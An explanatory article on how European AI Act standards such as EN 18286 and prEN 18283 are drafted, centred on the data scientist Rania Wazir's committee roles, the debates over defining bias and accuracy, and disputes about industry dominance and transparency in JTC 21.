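# Rania Wazir on civil society and diverse participation in AI standardization

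## How AI standards are made and where Rania Wazir takes part

Rania Wazir is a mathematician and data scientist in Vienna who has worked on technical standards for artificial intelligence since 2019. A technical standard is a published document that sets out agreed definitions, requirements or test methods. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Standards are written by committees of experts from companies, universities, public authorities and civil society, who usually join through a national standards body, as Wazir did in Austria. Who sits on these committees has mattered more since 2024, when the European Union adopted its AI Act, because the Act sets goals for high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the technical detail to standards.

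Drafters of European standards use a few verbs with fixed meanings, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Changing "should" to "shall" therefore turns a recommendation into a requirement for everyone who claims to follow the standard.

### What a standard does under the AI Act

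The Act places broad duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 9, for instance, requires that the risk remaining after a provider's safety measures be acceptable. In a guide to the process, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) write that a standard could specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, how to judge this, and when to consult stakeholders about it. They contrast this with food safety, where experts can set a maximum lead content and a laboratory can check it. AI is too varied, and experience with it too short, to set many such limits, so they expect the AI standards to prescribe processes that rely on expert judgement, which makes it important who the experts are.

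Providers may ignore the standards and work from the legal text alone, but they then lose the presumption of conformity. If a product follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law) that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities and courts presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still try to show that the product breaks the law, but the Commission describes the presumption as shifting the burden of proof to the authority.

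### One standard from request to citation

EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to complete the procedure. It covers the quality management system, meaning the internal controls and documentation that Article 17 of the Act requires of every provider of high-risk AI systems.

The Commission starts the procedure with a standardisation request. It consults the standards organisations and other stakeholders on the text. These stakeholders include the Annex III organisations, four European bodies whose participation in standardization EU law supports: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. Representatives of the EU's governments must approve the request, and the standards organisations may decline it. In May 2023, the Commission sent the AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national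 standards bodies and committees. The request covers ten subjects, from risk management and datasets to human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission amended it in June 2025 to match the final law.

European committees prefer to reuse international work where they can. An international standard on AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the European Commission judged it unfit, so Europe had to write its own. In a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ in their basic understanding of "risk" and in the purpose of a management system.

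Working Group 2 of JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, was responsible for the drafting. National standards bodies appoint experts to such groups, and the Annex III organisations may send their own. CEN and CENELEC do not pay any of these experts. A code of conduct requires them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even when whoever pays their salary and travel would prefer otherwise. A draft advances to the next stage when the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus.

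At this stage, the Annex III organisations may join any working group and have the same rights there as all other experts, as CEN-CENELEC (2026) told committee officers in January. In the parent committee they are only observers. One of them, the small-business organisation SBS, leads Working Group 2, which is responsible for EN 18286. Seven Commission officials also follow JTC 21. They attend meetings, review drafts and advise on the law, but they do not write the text or vote.

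Outsiders see little of this, because confidentiality rules bar the experts from revealing working drafts or discussions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy. The Commission answered that drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The matter is still open. The Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) on 27 November.

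Each country's national mirror committee forms its position on European and international drafts, sends delegates to the committees that write them, and decides how the country votes. Companies, public authorities and civil society groups can join, typically for a fee. Austria's mirror committee, AG 001.42, is part of Austrian Standards' committee on information technology, according to that organisation's *Artificial intelligence*.

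CEN and CENELEC sent the draft of EN 18286, dated October 2025, to the national bodies for enquiry. This stage combines a vote with a call for comments, and it is the public's main chance to take part. Anyone in a member country may comment, including people who do not belong to their national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The comments go back to the working group, which can accept them, look for a compromise between countries that want opposite things, or reject them. Pouget and colleagues note that rejecting a country's comment outright is risky for the drafters, because that country may vote no in the next round. Rejecting a comment from an outside NGO or citizen carries no such risk unless a mirror committee takes up the point. Drafters sometimes remove a passage that proves too controversial, and the standard may then cover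 less than the Commission asked for.

In the formal vote, the national bodies accept or reject the finished text. A country voting yes may attach comments, but these should propose only minor edits. The Annex III organisations may also comment, and may submit a formal opinion that every voter can see while the ballot is open. CENELEC's *Digitalized Opinion Mechanism* (2025), a set of training slides for the online version of this procedure, says that it is "Not a voting right". According to *Annex III organizations*, an article from the German occupational safety body KAN, the EU regulation gives these organisations no vote and leaves the form of their participation to the standards organisations. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication in July.

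Other AI Act standards may skip the formal vote. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the work. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that won a positive vote at enquiry could go straight to publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and stressed that working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would stay open to all. But it concedes that when the formal vote is skipped, JTC 21 will deal with enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard. This is a real loss for groups that can take part only through the enquiry, because the text will be published unchanged even if their objections are sound. If the Commission then cites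 the standard, following it will give a presumption of conformity.

Publication by CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect of its own. The Commission first assesses whether the standard meets the request and fits the Act. In other fields it can hire outside consultants for this, but for the AI Act it relies on its own staff. Their checklist covers, among other things, whether the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could reproduce the tests. About a dozen officials had already tried it on all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. EN 18286 passed the assessment, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the day it became applicable, after the Commission published its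 decision in the Official Journal. So from July until mid-October a company could follow the standard without gaining a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and the member states may still object formally to a cited standard, in which case the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Where the standards stand in December 2026

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, counts one harmonised standard published in the Official Journal and describes the rest as under development. The published standard is EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC had missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. Their emergency measures set a target of the last quarter of 2026.

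On 29 May 2026 the Council and the Parliament adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk duties and lists the late standards as one reason. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring. (The Annex III organisations take their name from an annex to a different regulation.) For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the duties apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

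Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists unfinished JTC 21 drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, datasets, bias and conformity assessment, which is most of what the Commission requested. The bias draft, prEN 18283, was later issued as a draft standard in November, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page. Committees can still change most of the texts that are meant to carry the presumption of conformity, so arguments over who takes part can still affect the standards.

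### Wazir's route into the committees

Wazir earned a doctorate in arithmetic geometry at Brown University and held postdoctoral posts there and in Turin. She then worked in project and product management at Austria Card and taught mathematics at a private university in Vienna. She became a freelance data scientist in January 2017. Her clients included an energy company, for which she worked on optimization algorithms, and Amnesty International Italy, for which she collected and analysed offensive speech on social media.

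Wazir had also coordinated data4good, an initiative of the Vienna Data Science Group, since February 2018. She joined the group's board in January 2019. Her CV from early 2022 describes the work as outreach to more than 20 NGOs and social enterprises to match data science and AI to their needs. The initiative held a hackathon in April 2019, and she led a project that monitored social media during that year's Austrian parliamentary election.

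When Wazir joined AG 001.42 in March 2019, she was self-employed and spent part of her time giving technical help to organisations that lacked it. That is not enough to call her a civil society representative. Her CV lists the committee seat under Austrian Standards and does not mention an NGO that sent her.

The roles that followed are easier to date at the start than at the end.

| Role | Start | Latest sign of activity |
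|---|---|---|
| Member of AG 001.42 | March 2019 | Slides of July 2024 list work in Austrian committees |
| Austrian delegate to the ISO working group on trustworthiness | May 2020 | The same slides list work in ISO/IEC groups on trustworthy AI |
| Vice-chair of AG 001.42 | March 2021 | CV of early 2022 |
| Austrian delegate to JTC 21 | May 2021 | Later profile mentions plenaries and working groups |
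| Project editor, ISO/IEC 12792 | Between early 2022 and July 2024 | Finished: standard published in 2025 |
| Project editor, ISO/IEC 23282 | Between early 2022 and July 2024 | Draft still in development in July 2026 |
| Head of delegation | Undated | Same later profile |

The vice-chair post is the least certain of Wazir's roles, since her later slides and profile leave it out. It is safest to treat it as a role she held in 2021 and 2022. Her start date for JTC 21 is a month before the committee's first meeting and presumably marks her nomination. The best evidence for the two editorships is Wazir (2024), *EU AI Act and Standards*, a set of workshop slides that marks both as ongoing. The later profile is from StandICT.eu, an EU-backed fellowship programme for standards experts. In it, Wazir describes sharing knowledge with newcomers "as head of delegation attending plenaries", as project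 editor and as a working group expert, and reports a fellowship for contributing to prEN 18283, the bias standard.

These posts carry different kinds of influence. As a member of AG 001.42, Wazir helps decide how Austria votes, whereas ANEC and ETUC have no vote at European level. A project editor keeps the draft and works in the committee's comments, but the committee decides. Both of Wazir's editorships were at SC 42, the international AI committee of ISO and IEC, whose standards are only indirectly connected to the AI Act. An international standard brings a presumption of conformity only if a European standard adopts or refers to it and the Commission cites the result. Wazir links ISO/IEC 12792, on transparency, and ISO/IEC 23282, on the accuracy of language systems, to matching parts of the Commission's request. prEN 18283 has a more direct connection because JTC 21 is writing it to support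 the Act.

In January 2022, almost three years after joining the Austrian committee, Wazir co-founded leiwand.ai in Vienna. The firm researches bias in AI and sells consulting and training on trustworthy AI. Wazir began as managing director and is now chief technology officer. The July 2024 slides show a team of nine and list the two editorships and the committee work as examples of the firm's work. Since 2022, Wazir has therefore sat on the committees as co-founder of a company with a commercial interest in the subject, because firms that must comply with the AI Act are natural customers for its advice.

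## How committees settle what bias, accuracy and trustworthiness mean

A committee cannot require an AI system to be accurate or free of bias until its members agree on what those words mean. *Internationale AI Standardisierung* (Paul and Wazir, 2022) shows how hard this can be. It contains their slides for a talk in Vienna on 18 October 2022 to Plattform Industrie 4.0, an Austrian association for digital manufacturing. Martina Paul chaired AG 001.42, and Wazir was by then project editor of ISO/IEC 12792.

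### Bias

Paul and Wazir start with two definitions of bias from the Oxford English Dictionary. The first is an inclination or prejudice for or against a person or group, especially an unfair one. The second is a systematic distortion of a statistical result by a factor that the calculation did not allow for. A discrimination lawyer would probably use the first and a statistician the second. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is biased only in the statistical sense. A hiring model trained on the decisions of an employer who preferred men may predict those decisions without statistical distortion and still be biased in the first sense.

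The debate took a year and a half or more, and the next slide contains only the words "1,5 Jahre +". Paul and Wazir do not report who argued for which sense. Agreement came slowly, but some of the delay may be ordinary committee procedure.

SC 42 finally defined bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups in comparison to others". It added a note that treatment means any kind of action, including perception, representation, prediction and decision. The definition appeared in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 in November 2021, and SC 42 reused it in ISO/IEC 22989, its 2022 standard on AI terminology. JTC 21 adopted the whole report in December 2023 as CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023).

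This definition includes neither prejudice nor unfairness. A medical system that recommends breast screening to women more often than to men is biased under the definition, but nobody would want to correct it. The committee therefore needed a second term, "unwanted bias", for differences that should be removed. The definition of bias does not specify who has to find a difference unwanted, or on what grounds.

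ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), the original report, covers fairness under a separate heading. It traces unwanted bias to human thinking, data and engineering decisions. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 defined types of bias, including societal bias, non-representative samples and poor choices of algorithm.

The report also covers several ways to measure fairness, which can conflict. Demographic parity means a system selects the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity means it selects the same share of the qualified people in each group, and predictive equality means it selects the same share of the unqualified people in each group. Equalized odds requires both equality of opportunity and predictive equality.

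Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for jobs, and 50 in one group and 20 in the other are qualified. A system that picks exactly the qualified applicants satisfies every one of these measures except demographic parity, because it selects 50% of one group and 20% of the other. Hiring 35 people from each group would achieve parity, but the employer would have to reject 15 qualified people from the first and hire 15 unqualified people from the second. Arithmetic can't resolve this conflict. Someone might also ask who decided what counts as qualified, and whether earlier discrimination explains the gap.

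### Accuracy

The word "accuracy" appeared 13 times in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, and Paul and Wazir point out that the draft never defined it. They found one definition in ISO/IEC TS 4213, a specification for measuring how well AI systems classify things:

accuracy = correctly classified samples ÷ all classified samples

Their example is a test for a disease that affects 0.01% of the population. A system that answers "negative" for everyone is 99.99% accurate. In a million people, it is right about the 999,900 who are healthy and misses all 100 who are ill.

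A useful system can even score lower than a useless one. Suppose a second system finds 90 of the 100 patients but also raises a false alarm for 1,000 healthy people. It is right about 90 patients and 998,900 healthy people, so its accuracy is 99.899%, slightly below that of the system that finds nobody. If a standard set a minimum of 99.95% by this formula, the second system would fail even though the first would pass.

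The formula also applies only to classification. ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines accuracy more broadly, as the closeness of results to true values or values that people accept as true. Paul and Wazir say this does not clarify how to measure accuracy, and ask what the accuracy of a machine translation would be. A sentence can have several good translations, so there may be no single true value to compare the machine translation with.

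ISO/IEC 23282, another international standard that Wazir has worked on, addresses this problem for systems that process language. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft explains how to select, carry out and interpret evaluation methods, including ones that do not produce a number. It also sets requirements for how evaluators apply the metrics and for the technical resources they use. By February 2026, national bodies had approved the draft with comments.

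### Transparency and trustworthiness

Paul and Wazir list questions about transparency instead of defining it. Does the term apply to a whole system or to its components? Is documentation enough, or must outsiders have access to the code? Who owes transparency to whom, and how much? Can too much of it endanger security or privacy?

ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, provides a taxonomy for transparency. In her StandICT.eu fellowship profile, Wazir explains that transparency helps other companies build safe systems on top of an AI product, deployers (the organisations that use a system) use it properly, and auditors and regulators supervise it. Each group needs different information. Someone refused a loan by a system would need something else, such as the reason for the refusal and a way to challenge it.

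Trustworthiness is broader still. An expert group appointed by the European Commission had already derived seven criteria for it from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability. Paul and Wazir ask what these criteria mean, how to put them into practice and how to guarantee that a system meets them.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". The slides compare this with a definition of quality from a 2006 ISO standard for subsea oil and gas equipment, "conformance to specified requirements". A buyer and a supplier can write a specification and test a product against it without consulting anyone else. For example, a welfare office might buy a fraud detection system that fully meets its specification, while the people who claim benefits find its decisions impossible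 to understand or contest. The system would have quality under the 2006 definition, but whether it was trustworthy would depend on whether the claimants counted as stakeholders.

Paul and Wazir draw a similar conclusion in general terms. They write that whether an AI system is trustworthy depends on stakeholders, who may have different perspectives and values, and on whether anyone can verify and validate the system.

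### Are these questions for specialists?

This conclusion can support an argument for broad participation, although the slides do not make that argument. If stakeholders expect different things, the people who attend a consensus-based committee have to choose which expectations become requirements. They usually know best what their own employers or members expect, and will object to a draft that ignores those expectations. A committee without patients, workers or job applicants is therefore more likely to overlook what those groups expect.

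The argument takes its starting point, that trustworthiness depends on stakeholders with differing values, from Paul and Wazir, and the rest is inference. Their own reasons for joining a committee are that the work is varied and exciting and offers a chance to shape the future of AI. They list ethicists and trade unions among the participants as well as engineers. The argument is weakest where it assumes that people must attend for their expectations to count. An engineer can read the Charter of Fundamental Rights or survey patients, and a delegate from a consumer group may know little about a rare disease.

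In a written answer printed in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, the European Commission acknowledged that most committee participants come from industry but defended this as "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". It added that its request to CEN and CENELEC stresses inclusiveness and the need for expertise in fundamental rights.

The rare-disease example partly supports the Commission, because it takes some statistical training to see that 99.99% accuracy can be worthless. A committee full of patients might have accepted the figure. But after rejecting the bad metric, the committee still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional patient found. A false alarm may put someone through a frightening week and an invasive test, but a patient whose case is missed may die. Statisticians can calculate how many of each error a given system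 will produce, but their training doesn't determine which balance is acceptable, and patients, doctors and insurers may reasonably disagree about it.

Leaving definitions to specialists also works best where they have an established practice to write down. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith writes in *What happened* that the EU is asking for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". In those areas the committee has to make new choices, and most of the specialists making them work for companies that the standards will affect.

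ISO/IEC's report on bias supports the same conclusion. Its guidance for the start of an AI project includes entries on identifying stakeholders and on experts from other disciplines. The guidance is for developers and does not cover who should sit on committees. But if a developer needs outside views to find unwanted bias in one product, a committee whose text will apply to thousands of products has at least as much reason to seek them.

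Some critics doubt that broader participation would be enough. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC asked Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, how anyone can technically translate human rights into standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that a company can take every prescribed step against bias and the harm may remain. If they are right, a more diverse committee would write better definitions but would still make decisions that belong to legislators and courts.

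Broad participation also takes time. Defining bias took at least a year and a half, and the AI Act standards are already late. The case for broad participation is therefore stronger for some decisions than for others. Specialists should be able to settle whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure. But deciding which errors and which differences between groups are acceptable needs to involve the people who will bear them, or someone who can speak for them.

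### The European bias standard

JTC 21 faces that choice in prEN 18283, its draft standard on managing bias. Europe had already adopted ISO/IEC TS 12791, a specification on unwanted bias, but *Standardised bias?*, a commentary in Internet Policy Review, stresses that it is not a standard. prEN 18283 is meant to support the Act's rules on data and sets requirements for assessing and treating bias. ETUC explains that it covers bias in the data that developers use to build, train or test a system, and bias from algorithmic factors such as design choices. A companion draft, prEN 18284, defines ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. Paul and Wazir had named representative data in 2022 as something standards could define.

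The scope of prEN 18283 also affects whose objections count. Both ETUC's summary and DIN's abstract of the draft define unwanted bias by what the provider and deployer want, and neither mentions the people the system affects. ETUC's summary limits the scope to bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, judged by what they themselves specified for the system. Suppose an employer deliberately orders a system that marks down applicants with career gaps, and this excludes many women who took parental leave. Under ETUC's wording, the employer could argue that the difference was intended and that the standard does not cover it. The AI Act and discrimination law would still apply, but the standard would give the rejected applicants little help. DIN's abstract is a little wider because it "includes" bias that the provider and deployer do not want, which leaves room for other kinds.

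Wazir contributed to the draft in JTC 21's working group on engineering aspects. Her profile does not describe her as its editor or identify the passages she worked on, so the wording of the scope cannot be attributed to her. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* lists another fellow, Patrick Bezombes of France, as convenor.

In StandICT.eu's profile, Wazir calls the standard one of the first with detailed requirements for detecting and managing bias, and hopes developers will use it beyond the AI Act. She expects it to help industry, particularly SMEs, which often cannot afford to research suitable methods themselves. Consumers should gain protection from discrimination, and regulators and auditors should find developers working more systematically. She also wants quality and fairness to become a selling point for European AI products. She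 set out these hopes for a funder, and nobody can test them until companies use the standard. In the profile, she presents consumers as beneficiaries and leaves open whether they should help write the standard.

Experts spent three days on both drafts at a workshop in Delft in early January 2026. In February, ETUC reported that the committee aimed to send the drafts to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC have not yet adopted the November draft of prEN 18283. If they use their accelerated procedure and the enquiry vote is positive, a group that objects to the scope may have to wait until the next edition for a change.

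## How much weight industry has in the committees

Two of the slides that Paul and Wazir showed in 2022 are headed "Wer macht bei den Standards mit?" (who takes part in standards?). The first lists universities and research institutes, large companies and SMEs, and NGOs such as consumer groups and trade unions. The second lists professions, from machine learning engineers and auditors to lawyers, linguists and psychologists. Both slides are part of an invitation to join, and they show the range of people who take part but not how many of each. Elsewhere, the slides give the size of the Austrian committee, which meets every month or two, as 56 people, but they don't break that number down by employer.

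Neither these slides nor Wazir's later profiles contain a complaint that industry dominates the committees. The closest is a line in a short biography, *Rania Wazir, PhD*, about "opening up the field" to researchers and practitioners from diverse backgrounds, but it refers to AI as a whole and does not mention committees. The criticism of industry's weight comes from other people.

### Counting the participants

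CEN and CENELEC publish no list of who sits on JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own for a January 2025 report. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved and a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people.

| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
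| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The headline figure of 55% of places for corporate interests is the sum of the first two rows. Companies alone hold well under half. More than half of the company representatives were European, and most European firms had only one representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, or under 3% of the total, so if these firms dominate the committee, it is not through headcount.

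The list is also incomplete, and nobody outside knows by how much. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. Six months later, CEN-CENELEC reported that JTC 21 draws on over 1,000 experts from more than 25 countries. If the true total were 200, the finding would be fairly robust, because industry and consultancies would lose their majority only if they supplied no more than 22 of the 57 missing people. If it were 1,000, the list would cover only one participant in seven and could be badly unrepresentative.

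The two totals probably measure different things, though neither organisation explains its figure. Austria's mirror committee had 56 members, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted 89 on the British committee and 52 on the Dutch. At that size, 25 national committees would have well over 1,000 members in total, many of whom may never attend a JTC 21 meeting.

Corporate Europe Observatory seems too confident in seeing no reason to think that some participants are more likely than others to advertise their membership. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act can win customers by mentioning a committee seat, while a civil servant gains little from it. Campaigners also have reasons to publicise their work. The percentages could be too high or too low, so they are best read as rough estimates.

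### Attending, drafting and voting

A headcount doesn't distinguish members who skim the minutes from those who write the clauses. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write standards. Large firms can pay staff to do that writing. But the few civil society experts on JTC 21 are very active in its working groups, and because these groups work by consensus, one persistent expert can have more influence than ten silent ones.

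Large firms also have an advantage because they can join the national body of every country where they have a branch. One expert with long experience described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points. This looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen employees of one company defend each other's comments while representing different countries. These are recollections, and the first is anonymous, so they show that the tactic exists but not how often firms use it.

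National committees also decide how each country votes. The evidence on them is better because a few publish their members. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* puts the corporate share at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. There is no comparable breakdown for Austria.

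Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Heads of delegation, who have included Wazir, must present the position their national committee agreed on, not their employer's. But they can still influence the outcome. An anonymous JTC 21 expert said that a delegate can abstain in a way that prompts everyone else to object, or support a proposal so weakly that the support counts for little.

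The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is a better test of industry's weight than any of these numbers, because its outcome is known. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for this international standard to serve as the AI Act's standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited it at SC 42 and was also the editor for the item at JTC 21. The European committee nevertheless agreed to review the standard line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unfit, and Europe now has EN 18286 instead.

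The companies lost on the main point, even though they had many representatives on the committee and drafted the text. They may still have gained time, since the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate, but offered no proof. Because the Commission was on the winning side, we can't tell from this case whether consumer groups and unions could have won without it.

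The same expert gave a second example that supports the critics more clearly. ISO and IEC define risk in a way that would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against their own opportunities and profit. Specialists at SC 42 had worked with this definition for years, and nobody there challenged it until it came up at JTC 21, where the membership was more diverse and had the law in mind.

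Under the emergency measures of October 2025, a small group took over the most delayed drafts. In response, leaders of several AI standards asked for the consensus process to be restored. Because the group is so small, the choice of its members matters more than the balance of the full committee.

### Who counts as independent

In January 2025 the European Commission conceded that most participants in JTC 21 came from industry, but it had no official figures. In February 2026 it reported the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. It said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts.

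The results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission's reply does not give the number of respondents or define who counts as an independent. If campaigners and academics were more eager than company staff to answer a questionnaire about diversity, the results would overstate their share.

But both accounts could be accurate, even for the same set of people, because who has the majority depends largely on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counts 78 of the 143 people as corporate, including 24 consultants. If seven of those consultants called themselves independent, the corporate side would drop to 71, which is less than half.

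Suppose Wazir was one of the 143. As a freelancer in 2019, she could reasonably have called herself independent on a questionnaire, though Corporate Europe Observatory could also reasonably have filed her under consultancies. By the time of the count she was running leiwand.ai, so she would have been among the 78 company or consultancy representatives. The figures would not have reflected her monitoring work for Amnesty International Italy, her study of biased algorithms for the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, or her seat on the Austrian UNESCO commission's advisory committee on AI ethics. Leiwand.ai is also a small firm, and EU law supports the participation of small firms because large ones tend to crowd them out. The count would therefore add her to industry's share, even though her participation could also be seen as a remedy for industry's dominance.

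"Independent" is also a poor label for Wazir, since her firm has a commercial interest in the standards. Its interest may conflict with that of the large AI companies. A firm that sells help with bias stands to gain from strict requirements, whereas Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards built on best practice to enforceable ones. Knowing who employs an expert, who pays for their committee time and who their main clients are would help readers judge the expert's position better than such a label does.

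Much of the information about Wazir's affiliations and funding is public, including her firm and the EU-backed fellowship that supported her work on the bias standard. It is harder to find out whom consultants at Deloitte or Ernst & Young represent, and each firm has several people on JTC 21. In meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large corporations pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the corporations have no office. Nobody can check this unless consultants disclose their clients.

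### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, mainly about disclosure. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules the Commission applies to its own expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies.

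The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with recent case law. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016 that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In 2024 the court confirmed that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Anjinho put 13 questions to the Commission, including how many JTC 21 members represent industry, consultancies, public authorities, civil society and universities.

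The Commission could not use official statistics to say how much weight industry has in the committees. The platform that JTC 21 uses records which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The Commission therefore has no official record of whose staff are writing the standards, even though it requested them and decides whether to give them legal effect.

The Commission accepted that it is responsible for monitoring the process and checking the results, but insisted that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. It rejected the expert-group rules because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Any company that sells AI systems has such a conflict, so the rule would exclude most of the people who know how these systems work.

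This is a good reason not to copy the whole rulebook, but it doesn't apply to the more modest demand that experts say who they work for, because a Microsoft engineer can disclose an employer and stay on the committee. On that demand, the Commission wrote only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. That worry may be fair for draft standards, which the two organisations hope to sell once they are finished, but it is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce sales.

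Anjinho seems to have found the answer on transparency incomplete too. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she praised the detailed reply but wrote that important issues remained. She noted that the Court had required public access to finished standards but had not decided whether the same public interest covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness.

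She closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. It is not yet clear whether the Commission will follow them.

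The inquiry concerned only the Commission's conduct and found no administrative fault. The summary contains no statement that interests on JTC 21 are balanced, which would be hard to establish without a list of employers.

### What the Commission can control

The Ombudsman's decision relies partly on the Commission's power to check the result. In *European standardization in flux*, the Amsterdam political scientists Hennessy and Mügge describe how far that power reaches, drawing on more than fifty documents and ten off-the-record interviews. They distinguish hard control, which rests on law or money, from soft control, which works through persuasion.

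The EU's strongest power over CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI is legal recognition. EU law gives them the exclusive right to write harmonised standards, and the EU could in principle take it away. The EU can also change the rules they work under, as it did in 2022 after the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing all stakeholders. Since then, only national standards bodies may take decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. This removed one way for companies to vote on those standards, but it didn't change the national committees, where companies hold half the seats or more in the three countries with published figures.

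The Commission and the European Free Trade Association can also exert influence through money, since they help to fund all three organisations. ETSI's share fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. The cut shows how much funding they can withdraw, but nobody has publicly explained it, so it doesn't show that anyone meant to use it as pressure.

Soft control is harder to observe. The Commission's expert group promoted the phrase "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and JTC 21 and ISO now both use it throughout their work. Two JTC 21 experts told Hennessy and Mügge that Commission officials step in when drafts stray from the AI Act, though the researchers treat this with caution because so few people could confirm it. One policymaker said that knowledge of the substance wins arguments in standard-setting and political pressure does not, which would mean that officials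 need expertise to persuade a committee, like everyone else.

The Commission can also refuse to cite a finished standard, and the AI Act lets it write its own "common specifications" if the standards fall short. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so. Hennessy and Mügge warn that using these powers heavily could damage the legitimacy of European standardization, which depends on the standards bodies being more than an arm of the Commission.

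These powers protect the public against a standard that falls below what the law requires. They help less where the law leaves a choice, such as how much remaining bias in an algorithm is acceptable. Hennessy and Mügge consider that question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies. If the Act permits several answers, the Commission could approve any of them, and the committee would decide which one it receives.

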